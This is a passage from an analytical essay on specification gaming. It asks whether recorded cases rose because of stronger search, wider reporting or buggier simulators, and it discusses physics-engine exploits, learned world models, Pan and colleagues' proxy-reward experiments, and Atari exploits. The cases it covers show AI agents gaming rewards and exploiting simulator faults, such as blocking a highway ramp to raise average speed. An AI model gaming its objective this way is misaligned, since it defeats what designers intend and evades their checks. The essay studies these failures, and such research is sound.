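The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose entries rose 40-fold, papers rose 20-fold, and training runs per paper rose fivefold. Entries per paper would have doubled, which looks like a real increase in gaming. But the total number of runs would have risen 100-fold, so entries per run would have fallen by 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but researchers probably did more runs per paper as computers became cheaper.

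Even an exact count of runs would not show whether a rise in entries per run came from better search, closer observation or greater willingness to report. But if entries per run were flat or falling, the growth in the record would no longer support the claim that stronger search finds more exploits.

### When publicity produces reports

Drug safety monitoring has a related problem, which specialists call stimulated reporting. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration but do not have to. Reports about a drug often increase after a safety warning, a lawsuit or a news story, even when the drug is doing no more harm than before.

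Suppose a drug harms 1,000 people a year and doctors report 5 percent of the cases, so the regulator receives 50 reports. If a newspaper then writes about the side effect and doctors start to report 15 percent, the regulator receives 150 reports a year, even though the drug harms the same number of people. The reports also omit people who took the drug and were not harmed, just as a list of exploits omits agents that behaved as intended.

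The gaming record contains some direct evidence of stimulated reporting. After the list attracted attention, it received a number of new submissions. The copy labels four entries as anonymous submissions through the form. Two concern events from 2019, but the other two are much older. One is a 1994 artificial life simulation in which a species spent most of its time mating and eating its own young. The other is a 2008 strategy game in which computer players learned to crash the game to avoid losing. Somebody had known about each of these older cases for some time before an invitation to contribute led to its submission.

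The totals also indicate that publicity increased the number of recorded exploits from earlier years. The copy has 35 entries with sources from 2017 or earlier, but the whole list had only 30 entries when it launched in April 2018, so at least five of the older cases must have been added later.

This kind of addition makes the record more complete. It would tend to flatten the trend if people contributed cases from all periods equally, but they are more likely to contribute recent ones. A researcher who hears about the list in 2018 will think first of an experiment from last month, and may have lost the notes from one in 1999. Publicity can therefore raise the count more for recent years than for earlier ones.

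Drug regulators can examine this effect because a report normally gives both the date of the side effect and the date of the report. The spreadsheet gives the year of the original source but not the date Krakovna added the entry. Archived versions of the spreadsheet could supply the missing dates. With a series of them, a researcher could measure how long cases from each period took to reach the list, and estimate how many cases from 2018 would have been on it if people had looked for them only as hard as they looked for cases from 1998.

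### How reliable are the entries?

For most entries, there is good evidence that the events described happened, such as a research paper, a video or a first-hand account from the person who ran the experiment. But the original source of ten entries is a YouTube video, a bug report, a set of slides, a developer's blog, a project page, a games news site, a forum comment or a tweet. Some of these are quite convincing. For example, a video of a simulated creature jumping out of bounds shows that the creature did so, whoever posted it.

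The forum comment is harder to assess because its readers cannot examine the program or repeat the experiment. In 2013 a Hacker News user, commenting on an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees, described a genetic algorithm that was supposed to classify images. According to the comment, the algorithm got the labels from the images' locations on the hard drive, which it detected from their load times. The story is plausible, and evolved circuits have exploited equally odd physical effects.

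Other entries describe real events that may not be specification gaming. The news site reported that computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous had begun attacking players with impossibly powerful weapons. The spreadsheet quotes the developer, who attributed this to a networking problem that merged the properties of different weapons. If so, the ships did not find the weapons by searching. Another entry describes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intended feature. In a third, a language model produced obscene text because a programmer had accidentally reversed the sign of its reward. The model was doing what the faulty code rewarded and had not found a loophole.

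A well-known story about tanks shows that an unverified account can circulate for decades as a warning about machines that learn the wrong thing. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it did very well until somebody tried it on new pictures. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is about a bias in training data and isn't in Krakovna's spreadsheet.

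In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collects many versions of the story dating back to 1992 and finds no original source for any of them. The versions differ in almost every detail. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the photographs show American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood imitations. In some versions the tanks appear on the sunny days, and in one the difference comes from how the film was developed.

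Branwen thinks the tank story probably began as a question. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks. He suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal, who worked on a tank-recognition project in the early 1960s that may have been the subject of the talk, remembered the project as a success. His group could not publish the results because the Army agency that paid for the work classified the final reports. If Branwen is right, listeners repeated Fredkin's question as fact, and the classification kept Kanal's group from correcting them.

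Later writers left out the remaining doubts. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article. In a book from the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words but didn't call it a legend. Branwen found a similar change in a more recent story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. The researchers had trained the network badly on purpose, to test whether people would notice, but a writer in 2017 presented the flaw as an accident.

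Some people who repeat the tank story think its truth is unimportant. The programmer Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates a real problem so well. Branwen disagrees, because researchers can't use a myth to learn how common or serious the problem is, or to test a remedy. People who hear the story may also come to expect failures that are amusing and easy to spot, when the more worrying ones may be neither. A collection of entertaining exploits could mislead its readers in the same way, even if every story in it were true.

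Similar failures certainly do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a project in which students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The alcohol contained bubbles that differed from day to day. The trained program identified the insects surprisingly well, until the researchers found that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. This account comes from the person responsible and gives enough detail to explain the mistake, so it shows that such failures are possible whether or not the tank story is true.

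One verified case is enough to prove that specification gaming can happen, and the record contains dozens. Krakovna's argument that designers cannot foresee every loophole requires more than one case, but it would still hold without several doubtful entries. A claim that gaming has become more common requires much more evidence, because it compares one period with another, and a list of entirely true stories can still give a false picture of the trend.

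Doubtful entries do not explain the apparent rise, however. Eight of the ten entries with informal sources date from 2015 or later. Removing all ten from the spreadsheet would lower the share of entries from 2015 or later only from 63 percent to about 60 percent (31 of 52). Unreliable sources matter more for judging how subtle exploits were at different times. Few old cases are as subtle as the genetic algorithm that timed a hard drive, and the only evidence for that case is a forum comment.

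## Do richer simulators simply offer more bugs to exploit?

Wider reporting and collecting would have lengthened the record on their own, but the environments also changed. Eurisko edited a store of symbolic rules in the 1980s, while many agents of the late 2010s moved jointed bodies through simulated physics or played commercial video games. The newer environments may simply have contained more exploits for agents to find.

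### What makes an environment complex

People call an environment complex when it has many states and actions, has many interacting rules, or relies heavily on numerical approximation. These properties can vary independently, and they affect exploits differently.

The number of possible behaviours grows quickly with the number of actions. An agent with four actions can perform about a million sequences of ten actions, and an agent with eight can perform about a billion. Most of the extra behaviours are harmless, but a single new action can make an exploit possible. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move. The tic-tac-toe program of 1997 won by naming squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to store the board. The weakness was in the opponents' code, but the program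 could exploit it because it was allowed to choose such distant squares.

This kind of complexity is hard to separate from optimization power, because giving a robot finer control counts as both a richer environment and a stronger search.

Interacting rules create exploits because designers tend to check each rule alone. Five rules form 10 pairs and 20 rules form 190, so possible interactions grow much faster than the number of rules. In a simulated football game from 2019, each rule worked as written, but together they gave a player facing only the goalkeeper a strange way to score. The player kicked the ball out of bounds, and the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which gave the player a clear shot at the goal.

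A computer can't follow motion continuously, so a physics simulator moves everything forward in short time steps and stores each quantity with limited precision. These approximations make the simulated world differ from the one the designer had in mind, and an agent can exploit the resulting errors if they raise its score.

Adding rules or approximations to a simulator introduces new flaws, while adding states and actions mostly creates more ways to reach existing ones. Go, for example, has an enormous number of positions but short, exact rules and no simulated physics. A simulation of a few bouncing balls has simple rules but can contain many numerical errors.

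### How simulated physics gives away free energy

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using shorter time steps only for larger robots, because it treated robots with more cells as less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran in long time steps.

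When the simulator used a long time step, a robot's lowest cells could be above the floor at one check and below it at the next, without the simulator detecting a collision in between. The simulator then pushed the cells upward to correct the impossible position. This push gave the robot energy that its own movements had not produced, and by repeating the cycle the robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

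A longer time step can let a cell gain more spurious energy from the floor. If the simulator treats the floor as a spring of stiffness k, a cell at depth d gains energy ½kd² as the spring pushes it out. A real cell would have lost the same energy compressing the spring on the way in, but a cell that jumps to depth d between checks has lost nothing. At one metre per second, a cell can sink 1 millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds and 2 centimetres in a step of 0.02 seconds. Because the energy grows with the square of the depth, the step that is 20 times longer can produce 400 times as much spurious energy.

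Karl Sims had run into similar problems in 1994. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

A weight on a spring shows how twitching can produce energy. If the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω and the time step is h, one Euler step changes its position x and velocity v to

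x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values shows that each step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω², although a real spring would keep it constant. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a weight oscillating once a second gains about 0.4 percent per step, and one oscillating ten times a second gains about 39 percent. A creature that twitches faster can therefore get far more free energy from the same simulator.

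Creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited a separate error in the collision code. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions a video of "bloopers" in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways.

Robert Feldt's 1997 case involved a number too large to store. An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable attached to two drums, and software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt evolved this software in a simulation that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

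Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved software created a force so large that the number representing it sometimes exceeded the maximum value it could store and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress and a perfect score. The algorithm found this exploit quickly, which suggests that it was easier to reach than a good landing and did not require a strong search.

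### Errors in a learned simulator

Some newer environments are neural networks. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that had learned to predict what happens in a Doom level where the player must dodge fireballs. They then tested the agent in the real game.

At each moment the network predicts several possible continuations and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a temperature of 0.1, the network almost always follows the most likely continuation and never switches to one in which a fireball forms, so no matter what the agent does, the monsters don't shoot. Agents trained at this setting usually got a perfect 2,100 in the learned simulator but did worse in the real game than a random policy, which averaged 210.

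Even the weakest search would have scored well at that temperature. At other settings, the agent had to find particular movements that prevented the fireballs, and raising the temperature made these movements harder to find. But if the temperature was too high, the agent could not learn anything in the simulator.

Changing the temperature alters the environment but not the training method, so this is direct evidence that the quality of a simulator can affect how much gaming occurs. The evidence comes from one game and one learned model, and the paper does not count exploits at each setting.

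The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that the agent usually exploits the model by reaching situations far from the model's training data, where its predictions are poor. It suggests that this weakness may be why many earlier researchers learned models of an environment but did not fully replace the environment with them. If so, their caution kept some exploits out of the record before 2018, and the record would have grown when researchers became willing to train agents entirely inside learned models.

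### How many faults do simulators contain?

Software testers have looked for simulator faults without waiting for an agent to exploit them. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs and checks the results. It tested four physics engines, the programs that calculate motion in a simulation: Brax (Google), Warp (NVIDIA), Taichi (Taichi Graphics) and Nimble (Stanford University).

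The researchers needed a way to recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Under certain conditions, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state if the external forces are the same, so the test counted an error when an engine brought two clearly different starting states to nearly the same final state. A second test checked the engines' gradients, which are calculations of how a small change at the start would affect the result. Some training methods use gradients to improve an agent directly.

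Xiao and colleagues ran 10,000 inputs on each of eight combinations of engine and scene. Every engine simulated balls bouncing between walls, as well as a scene chosen for that engine.

| Engine | Errors with bouncing balls | Other scene | Errors in other scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brax | 1,183 | Robot arm | 475 |
| Nimble | 709 | Three-jointed robot batting balls | 833 |
| Taichi | 1,128 | Elastic object moving by changing shape | 455 |
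| Warp | 427 | Snake made of linked rods | 732 |

In each combination, between 4 and 12 percent of inputs produced an error. The reported total is 5,932, although the separate counts add up to 5,942. The balls caused more errors overall than the other scenes, which seems to count against the idea that richer simulations are buggier.

The comparison changes when it covers only errors in position and velocity. Many of the errors with balls were in the gradients, which ordinary evolutionary search does not use. In Brax, Nimble and Warp, the other scene produced more position errors and more velocity errors than the balls did. In Nimble, for example, 258 inputs led to position errors with the batting robot and 88 with the balls. An agent is more likely to get free energy from a wrong position or velocity than from a wrong gradient, so these figures somewhat support the buggy-simulator explanation.

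The researchers adjusted the test's settings by hand and treated 341 of the errors as possible false alarms. They also left out friction, partly because engines did not yet simulate it reliably, so the test could not find faults in how engines handle friction.

The counts do not show how many latent exploits there are, because one bug can produce hundreds of bad results and most bad results would not raise any agent's score. By the time of publication, Xiao and colleagues and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied each push twice, which doubled the change in velocity. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, much like the simulator that let soft robots sink into the floor ten years earlier. A Brax user had already found this problem after getting poor training results. The developers called it "definitely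 one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

The results show that well-funded engines still contained many faults in 2023, including a type that agents had exploited long before. But we can't tell from them whether simulators have become buggier, because nobody ran the same test on the simulators of the 1990s.

People may not notice such faults even when they see the results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 500 video clips of games with physics failures and 500 without. They sorted the failures into 17 types. Gravity failures, such as a police car hovering over a street, made up 40 percent, and objects passing through each other made up 13 percent.

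Li and colleagues found their clips mainly by searching YouTube and Reddit for terms such as "game physics glitches", so the collection can't show how often failures occur. They also didn't break the failures down by engine.

The researchers also surveyed 32 software practitioners. Twenty-eight said physics failures are hard to see with the naked eye, and 27 relied on visual inspection at least sometimes. Only three knew of specialised tools for detecting failures. Two-thirds had no more than two years' experience and only six were familiar with physics engines, so experts might have answered differently. But many people who train agents in a simulator are not experts in physics engines either. Automatic detectors did not do much better. The best one classified 69 percent of the clips correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

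### A test with the recorded cases

If buggier simulators caused the rise in recorded cases, exploits of implementation faults, where software does something its makers did not intend, should have become much more common over time. Exploits of scoring flaws, where a score or task rule works as written but rewards the wrong behaviour, should have stayed roughly level.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates systems that game a training signal from those that break the intended constraints of their environment, although it describes its categories as "somewhat overlapping". The collection of 26 anecdotes is a sequel to the one from 2018, and Lehman and Krakovna are among its co-authors.

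The 62 entries in Krakovna's spreadsheet can be sorted the same way, using their descriptions. Errors in a learned reward or a learned model of the environment need their own category, because nobody wrote the faulty rule by hand. The later column again includes the undated tweet.

| Type of flaw | Sources before 2015 | Sources from 2015 on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation fault | 7 | 9 | 16 |
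| Scoring or task rule | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Learned reward or model | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Doubtful | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 23 | 39 | 62 |

The earlier examples of implementation faults are the four physics cases from Sims, Feldt and Cheney, robots in the game NERO that walked up walls, computer players that learned to crash their strategy game, and a program that made an opponent disappear in a hockey game. The later ones include the tic-tac-toe program, a simulated creature that slid along by pushing one leg into the other, a character in the game Sonic that slipped through walls, and the hide-and-seek agents.

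These figures contradict the prediction. Implementation faults rose from 0.28 entries a year in 1990–2014 to 1.6 in 2015–2019, and scoring flaws rose from 0.4 to 2.4, so both increased about sixfold. Something that affected both types, such as more projects, more reporting or stronger search, would explain this better than buggier simulators alone.

The result is weak because it rests on 17 clear cases from the earlier period and 20 from the later one. Even if every entry were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the factor by which implementation faults grew relative to scoring flaws would run from about 0.25 to 3.5. The counts are therefore consistent with simulator bugs having become more than three times as important.

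The doubtful cases add further uncertainty.

| Case | Year of source | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's false claim of authorship | 1984 | It exploited both unprotected records and the way the program rated ideas |
| Circuit that needed a disconnected gate | 1997 | It used the physics of a real chip, not a fault in a simulator |
| Oscillator that picked up signals from nearby computers | 2002 | It also used real hardware |
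| GenProg's deleted target files | 2013 | The test program gave full marks when the files were missing |
| Images classified by hard-drive timing | 2013 | It used real hardware, and the source is a forum comment |
| Robot that forced its disabled gripper open | 2015 | It broke a constraint without an obvious fault in the code or score |
| Overpowered weapons in Elite Dangerous | 2016 | The bug was real, but the ships may not have searched for it |
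| Carbon atoms at a single point | 2018 | The faulty physics model was also the scoring rule |
| Robot arm that moved the table, not the block | 2018 | The designers may have forgotten to fix the table in place or to score its movement |
| Creatures that gained energy by suffocating | 2018 | The energy rule may have been a coding mistake or a bad design |
| Reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge | 2018 | The game's makers may have intended it |
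| Q*bert agent that jumped off with an enemy | 2018 | The spreadsheet describes a scoring loop, Lehman and colleagues a bug |
| Pinball agent that nudged the table | 2019 | The game allows nudging, and its limit may or may not have failed |
| Text generator with a reversed reward | 2019 | A coding error changed the scoring rule |

Whether implementation faults or scoring flaws rose faster depends on how these cases are classified. If all the earlier ones counted as scoring flaws and all the later ones as implementation faults, implementation faults would have risen about 12-fold and scoring flaws about fourfold. With the opposite classification, implementation faults would have risen less than fourfold and scoring flaws about tenfold.

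Errors in learned rewards and models are the best evidence for the buggy-simulator explanation. The spreadsheet lists no such cases before 2017 and eight from 2017 to 2019. Researchers had begun to use a new kind of approximate component, and agents exploited it. If these cases counted as implementation faults, that category would have grown about 11-fold. But the eight include all five of Jan Leike's contributions, so the increase also reflects what one contributor was working on.

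The test also assumes that people's habits of noticing, reporting and collecting flaws changed equally for each type. Online video, for example, may have drawn more attention to physics bugs than to flaws in a score. Researchers may also have reported simulator bugs privately to the developers, and collectors would not have seen those reports.

### Simple tasks and repaired simulators

Agents in the 1990s were already gaming simple tasks without exploiting any simulator bug. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for staying upright and for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

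Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal. Riding straight to a goal 20 metres away earns 20 points. Riding from 20 metres away to 10 metres and back earns only 10, but the agent can repeat this loop for as long as the trial lasts. If the agent also lost one point for every metre it moved away, a complete loop would earn nothing. The flaw is in a single line of the reward function, so a perfect physics simulator would not remove it.

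The soccer robot that Andrew Ng and colleagues reported in 1999 had a similar flaw. Its designers wanted to encourage it to play, so they rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible.

These cases show that gaming does not require a rich environment, but they do not show how often it happened in simple ones.

Simulators can also lose bugs as they mature, because developers can fix the bugs behind exploits that people notice. After Sims corrected his physics errors, his creatures evolved legitimate ways to move. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size for robots and changed how the time step was calculated. The NERO team fixed the bug that let robots walk up walls, and the robots then learned to walk around the walls.

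Whether the number of bugs falls depends on how quickly developers add new ones. If each year they add 20 bugs and remove a quarter of the existing ones, the total settles at 80. If they remove half, it settles at 40. A popular simulator that changes little could become safer with age, while one that keeps gaining features might not.

Developers do not always keep up with the bugs in their simulators. Xiao and colleagues could not use the latest version of Nimble in their tests because an update had introduced a bug that kept crashing it. In 2021, more than 20 years after Feldt's aircraft, an agent that learned to control a simulated cheetah caused an overflow error in the established physics engine MuJoCo. Bugs in old games can also remain indefinitely. According to Lehman and colleagues, the original developers of Q*bert did not know about the bug that gave an agent nearly a million points,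 even after decades of play.

### Why computing power and richer environments arrive together

Simulation and search share the same computing power, so a researcher with a faster machine can try more behaviours, simulate a more detailed world, or do some of both. Sims evolved his creatures on a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe how researchers later repeated his work on ordinary PCs with ready-made physics engines. Cheaper computing let more people run such searches, and the engines gave them detailed physics they had not written themselves. Taylor and Massey also point out deficiencies in those engines.

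Detailed scenes can take much longer to simulate than simple ones. On the same machine, Xiao and colleagues needed 1.5 hours to run 10,000 inputs with Taichi's bouncing balls and 104 hours with its elastic object, about 70 times as long. With a fixed amount of computing time, a researcher who chose the elastic object could run only a much smaller search. Rich environments therefore tend to become common only once computers are fast enough to run them many times. Researchers also have a reason to choose harder tasks as their agents improve, because they can't tell which method is better in an environment that every agent has mastered.

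More computing power can also remove flaws. Cheney's simulator used long time steps to save computation, and the soft robots exploited the resulting errors. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computation required but makes many errors smaller. A laboratory with more computing power could use it for a more accurate simulator, a stronger search or a more elaborate world, and each would affect the number of exploits differently.

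Faster hardware also doesn't guarantee more impressive results. In a second article, *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2014) observed that nearly 20 years of faster computers and better algorithms had not produced virtual creatures obviously more complex or natural than Sims's. This is another reason not to treat an experiment's date as a measure of how powerful its search was.

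To separate the effect of stronger search from that of a buggier simulator, an experiment would have to vary both. A researcher could run a weak and a strong search in the same simulator, first with a short time step and then with a long one, keeping the task and score the same. If the long step increased gaming equally for both searches, the simulator would be responsible for the increase. If it increased gaming much more for the strong search, the increase would depend on both the simulator's flaws and the search, and the whole increase could not be attributed to either alone.

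## What happens when the environment stays fixed and only the search grows stronger?

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' optimization power in four environments while keeping each environment and its reward fixed. They also measured the true reward, so they could count gaming without first having to notice odd behaviour.

### Nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulation, it decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

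The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a matching true reward. A misweighted proxy has the same components as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different measure of the designer's concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error takes its measurements over too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
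|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Sudden fall |
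| Riverraid | Penalises movement too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No fall |
| Glucose | Counts health risk, not cost | Ontological | Fall without a sudden shift |

The main test varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Depending on the environment, the largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, usually because the agents had begun to behave differently.

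Pan and colleagues checked the result by varying three other factors, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps, and agents with finer control earned less true reward. In the COVID simulation, they randomly tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

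The results for finer control and better information are weaker evidence than those for network size. Neither change clearly raised the proxy reward, and an agent that games its objective more effectively should score higher on it. Both changes also alter the environment a little, since they affect what the agent can do or see.

### How larger networks learned to block a highway

In a task where cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp, the designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded the cars' average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed traffic on the main road. Larger networks stopped their cars before they merged, so traffic on the main road flowed freely. The average speed rose because the main road carried far more cars than the ramp, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

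Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the main road and 2 are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 26 metres per second. If the two stop, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average over all 22 is 20 × 30 / 22, or 27.3. Blocking therefore earns more proxy reward. Over one kilometre, merging gives every car a commute of about 38 seconds. If the two blocked cars take ten minutes instead, the average commute is about 85 seconds.

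With N cars on the main road and M on the ramp, blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever merging would slow traffic by more than the fraction M/(N + M). In the example, this fraction is 9 percent and merging slows traffic by 13 percent. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the neural network, so the exploit exists for small networks too, whether or not they find it.

It is less clear why the small networks missed it, because stopping a car is not complicated. Perhaps a partial version of the exploit earns a low reward. A car that hesitates and then merges slows everybody down, so the agent may gain nothing until it stops completely.

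The COVID and glucose results are less obviously gaming. Larger networks tightened the COVID rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before people could see signs of an outbreak.

In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged this as a patient who wants the cheapest treatment would. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. A designer who cared mainly about health might consider both results successes, but the blocked highway is much harder to defend.

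### The proxies that did not go wrong

Larger networks lowered the true reward for only one of the four misweighted proxies, but for four of the five with ontological or scope errors.

A little algebra suggests why giving a term the wrong weight might do less damage than leaving it out. Let the true reward be x + y and the proxy x + wy, where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can give up an amount L of y to gain an amount G of x. If G is greater than L, the trade raises both rewards. If G is less than wL, the trade lowers the proxy reward, so training will not favour it. The agent games the proxy only when G lies between wL and L. With w at 0.5, this range covers gains between half of L and L, but if the proxy ignores y, it covers every gain smaller than L. Giving y too little weight therefore leaves fewer exploits for stronger search to find than omitting y does.

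Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a trained agent. Highly correlated pairs did not lead to gaming. Only the speed proxy on the merging highway had a negative correlation, and pairs of that kind led to the most gaming. But several harmful proxies had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, so a designer could not have relied on this check.

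In Riverraid, better search helped the designer. The researchers rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Players score by destroying enemies, and larger networks did shoot less. But they also steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the proxy reward.

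Some agents trained on this proxy found an unplanned bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator kept running. This let them stay alive without shooting and earn a high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues do not report how many agents did this or how large their networks were. They classify the proxy as harmless despite the bug, because the proxy and true rewards generally rose together as the networks grew.

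The Riverraid proxy that penalises movement too little is also more harmful than the table suggests. The true reward is for staying alive while moving smoothly. Both rewards rose early in training, but later the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The researchers apparently based their classification only on the effect of network size. If the effect of longer training counts too, six of the nine proxies went wrong.

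There is some doubt about the acceleration proxy as well. For a separate test of automatic detectors, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. The test seems to cover all four traffic proxies, and at least 70 percent of the labelled policies for each misweighted proxy were problematic. These labels are relative and leave out ambiguous policies, so network size may still make no difference. But they suggest that agents trained on the acceleration proxy could do badly for reasons other than network size.

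That leaves one proxy with no sign of trouble, the COVID proxy that underweights health, and the researchers report only the effect of network size for it.

### Which explanations the experiments rule out

In the network-size test, all the agents trained on a given proxy had the same simulator and reward, so the larger networks can't have done worse because their environment contained more exploits. Closer observation can't explain the result either, because the researchers calculated the true reward by a fixed rule. They also reported the proxies that did no harm, so selective publication is less of a concern. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the historical record that stronger search can cause more gaming.

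Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed and favoured environments with complicated actions, observations and dynamics, so their result of five out of nine does not estimate how often an ordinary designer's reward would fail under a stronger search. In a very simple environment, even a small network might find the policy with the highest proxy reward, so enlarging it would change nothing.

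Pan and colleagues acknowledge that network size is an imperfect measure of optimization power, because larger models are not always more capable. They also trained few agents, and the detector test had only 10 to 23 labelled policies for each proxy, so the exact network size at which behaviour shifted is uncertain.

The experiments also measure lost reward, which is different from the number of exploits. If a larger network blocks the ramp for longer, the true reward falls further even though the agent uses the same exploit.

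### Old games and new searches

Atari games offer a natural experiment because they have stayed the same for decades while the programs that play them have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight of these games with a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and combines the 50 best into a new one.

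This algorithm found two exploits in Q*bert, a game about hopping between platforms. In one, the agent stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but earned enough points to get another, so it could repeat the cycle.

Another agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the agent quickly gained almost a million points.

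The researchers compared the algorithm with their own reimplementation of a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI. They trained three agents with each method and tested every agent in 30 games of Q*bert. The table lists hours assuming 800 processors.

| Algorithm and training time | Best average score | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
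| Simple strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's strategy, 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| OpenAI's strategy, 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

More search helped, since no agent came near the highest score after one hour. But only one of the three runs of the simpler algorithm reached it after five hours, and the more specialised algorithm never did. Even the successful agent scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

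Variation between runs therefore seems to have mattered as well as the strength of the search. Finding the bug in one of three runs is compatible with a chance per run of anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. If the chance were 10 percent, a researcher who trained one agent would probably miss the bug, while a researcher who trained 20 would have an 88 percent chance of finding it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that different runs of an evolution strategy can end in very different solutions. The same algorithm did poorly in Seaquest, where most agents dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen.

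The training rules mattered too. Many researchers end a training game when the agent loses its first life, so the agent never sees the benefit of losing one life to earn another. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each game continue through all the lives, so the agent could learn the cycle in Q*bert.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found other exploits when they trained agents on 61 Atari games. One of their two methods was Rainbow, a well-known reinforcement-learning algorithm. Like many researchers, they clipped the rewards, treating any reward larger than 1 as 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent could earn more by knocking down the pins one by one, so it learned to avoid strikes.

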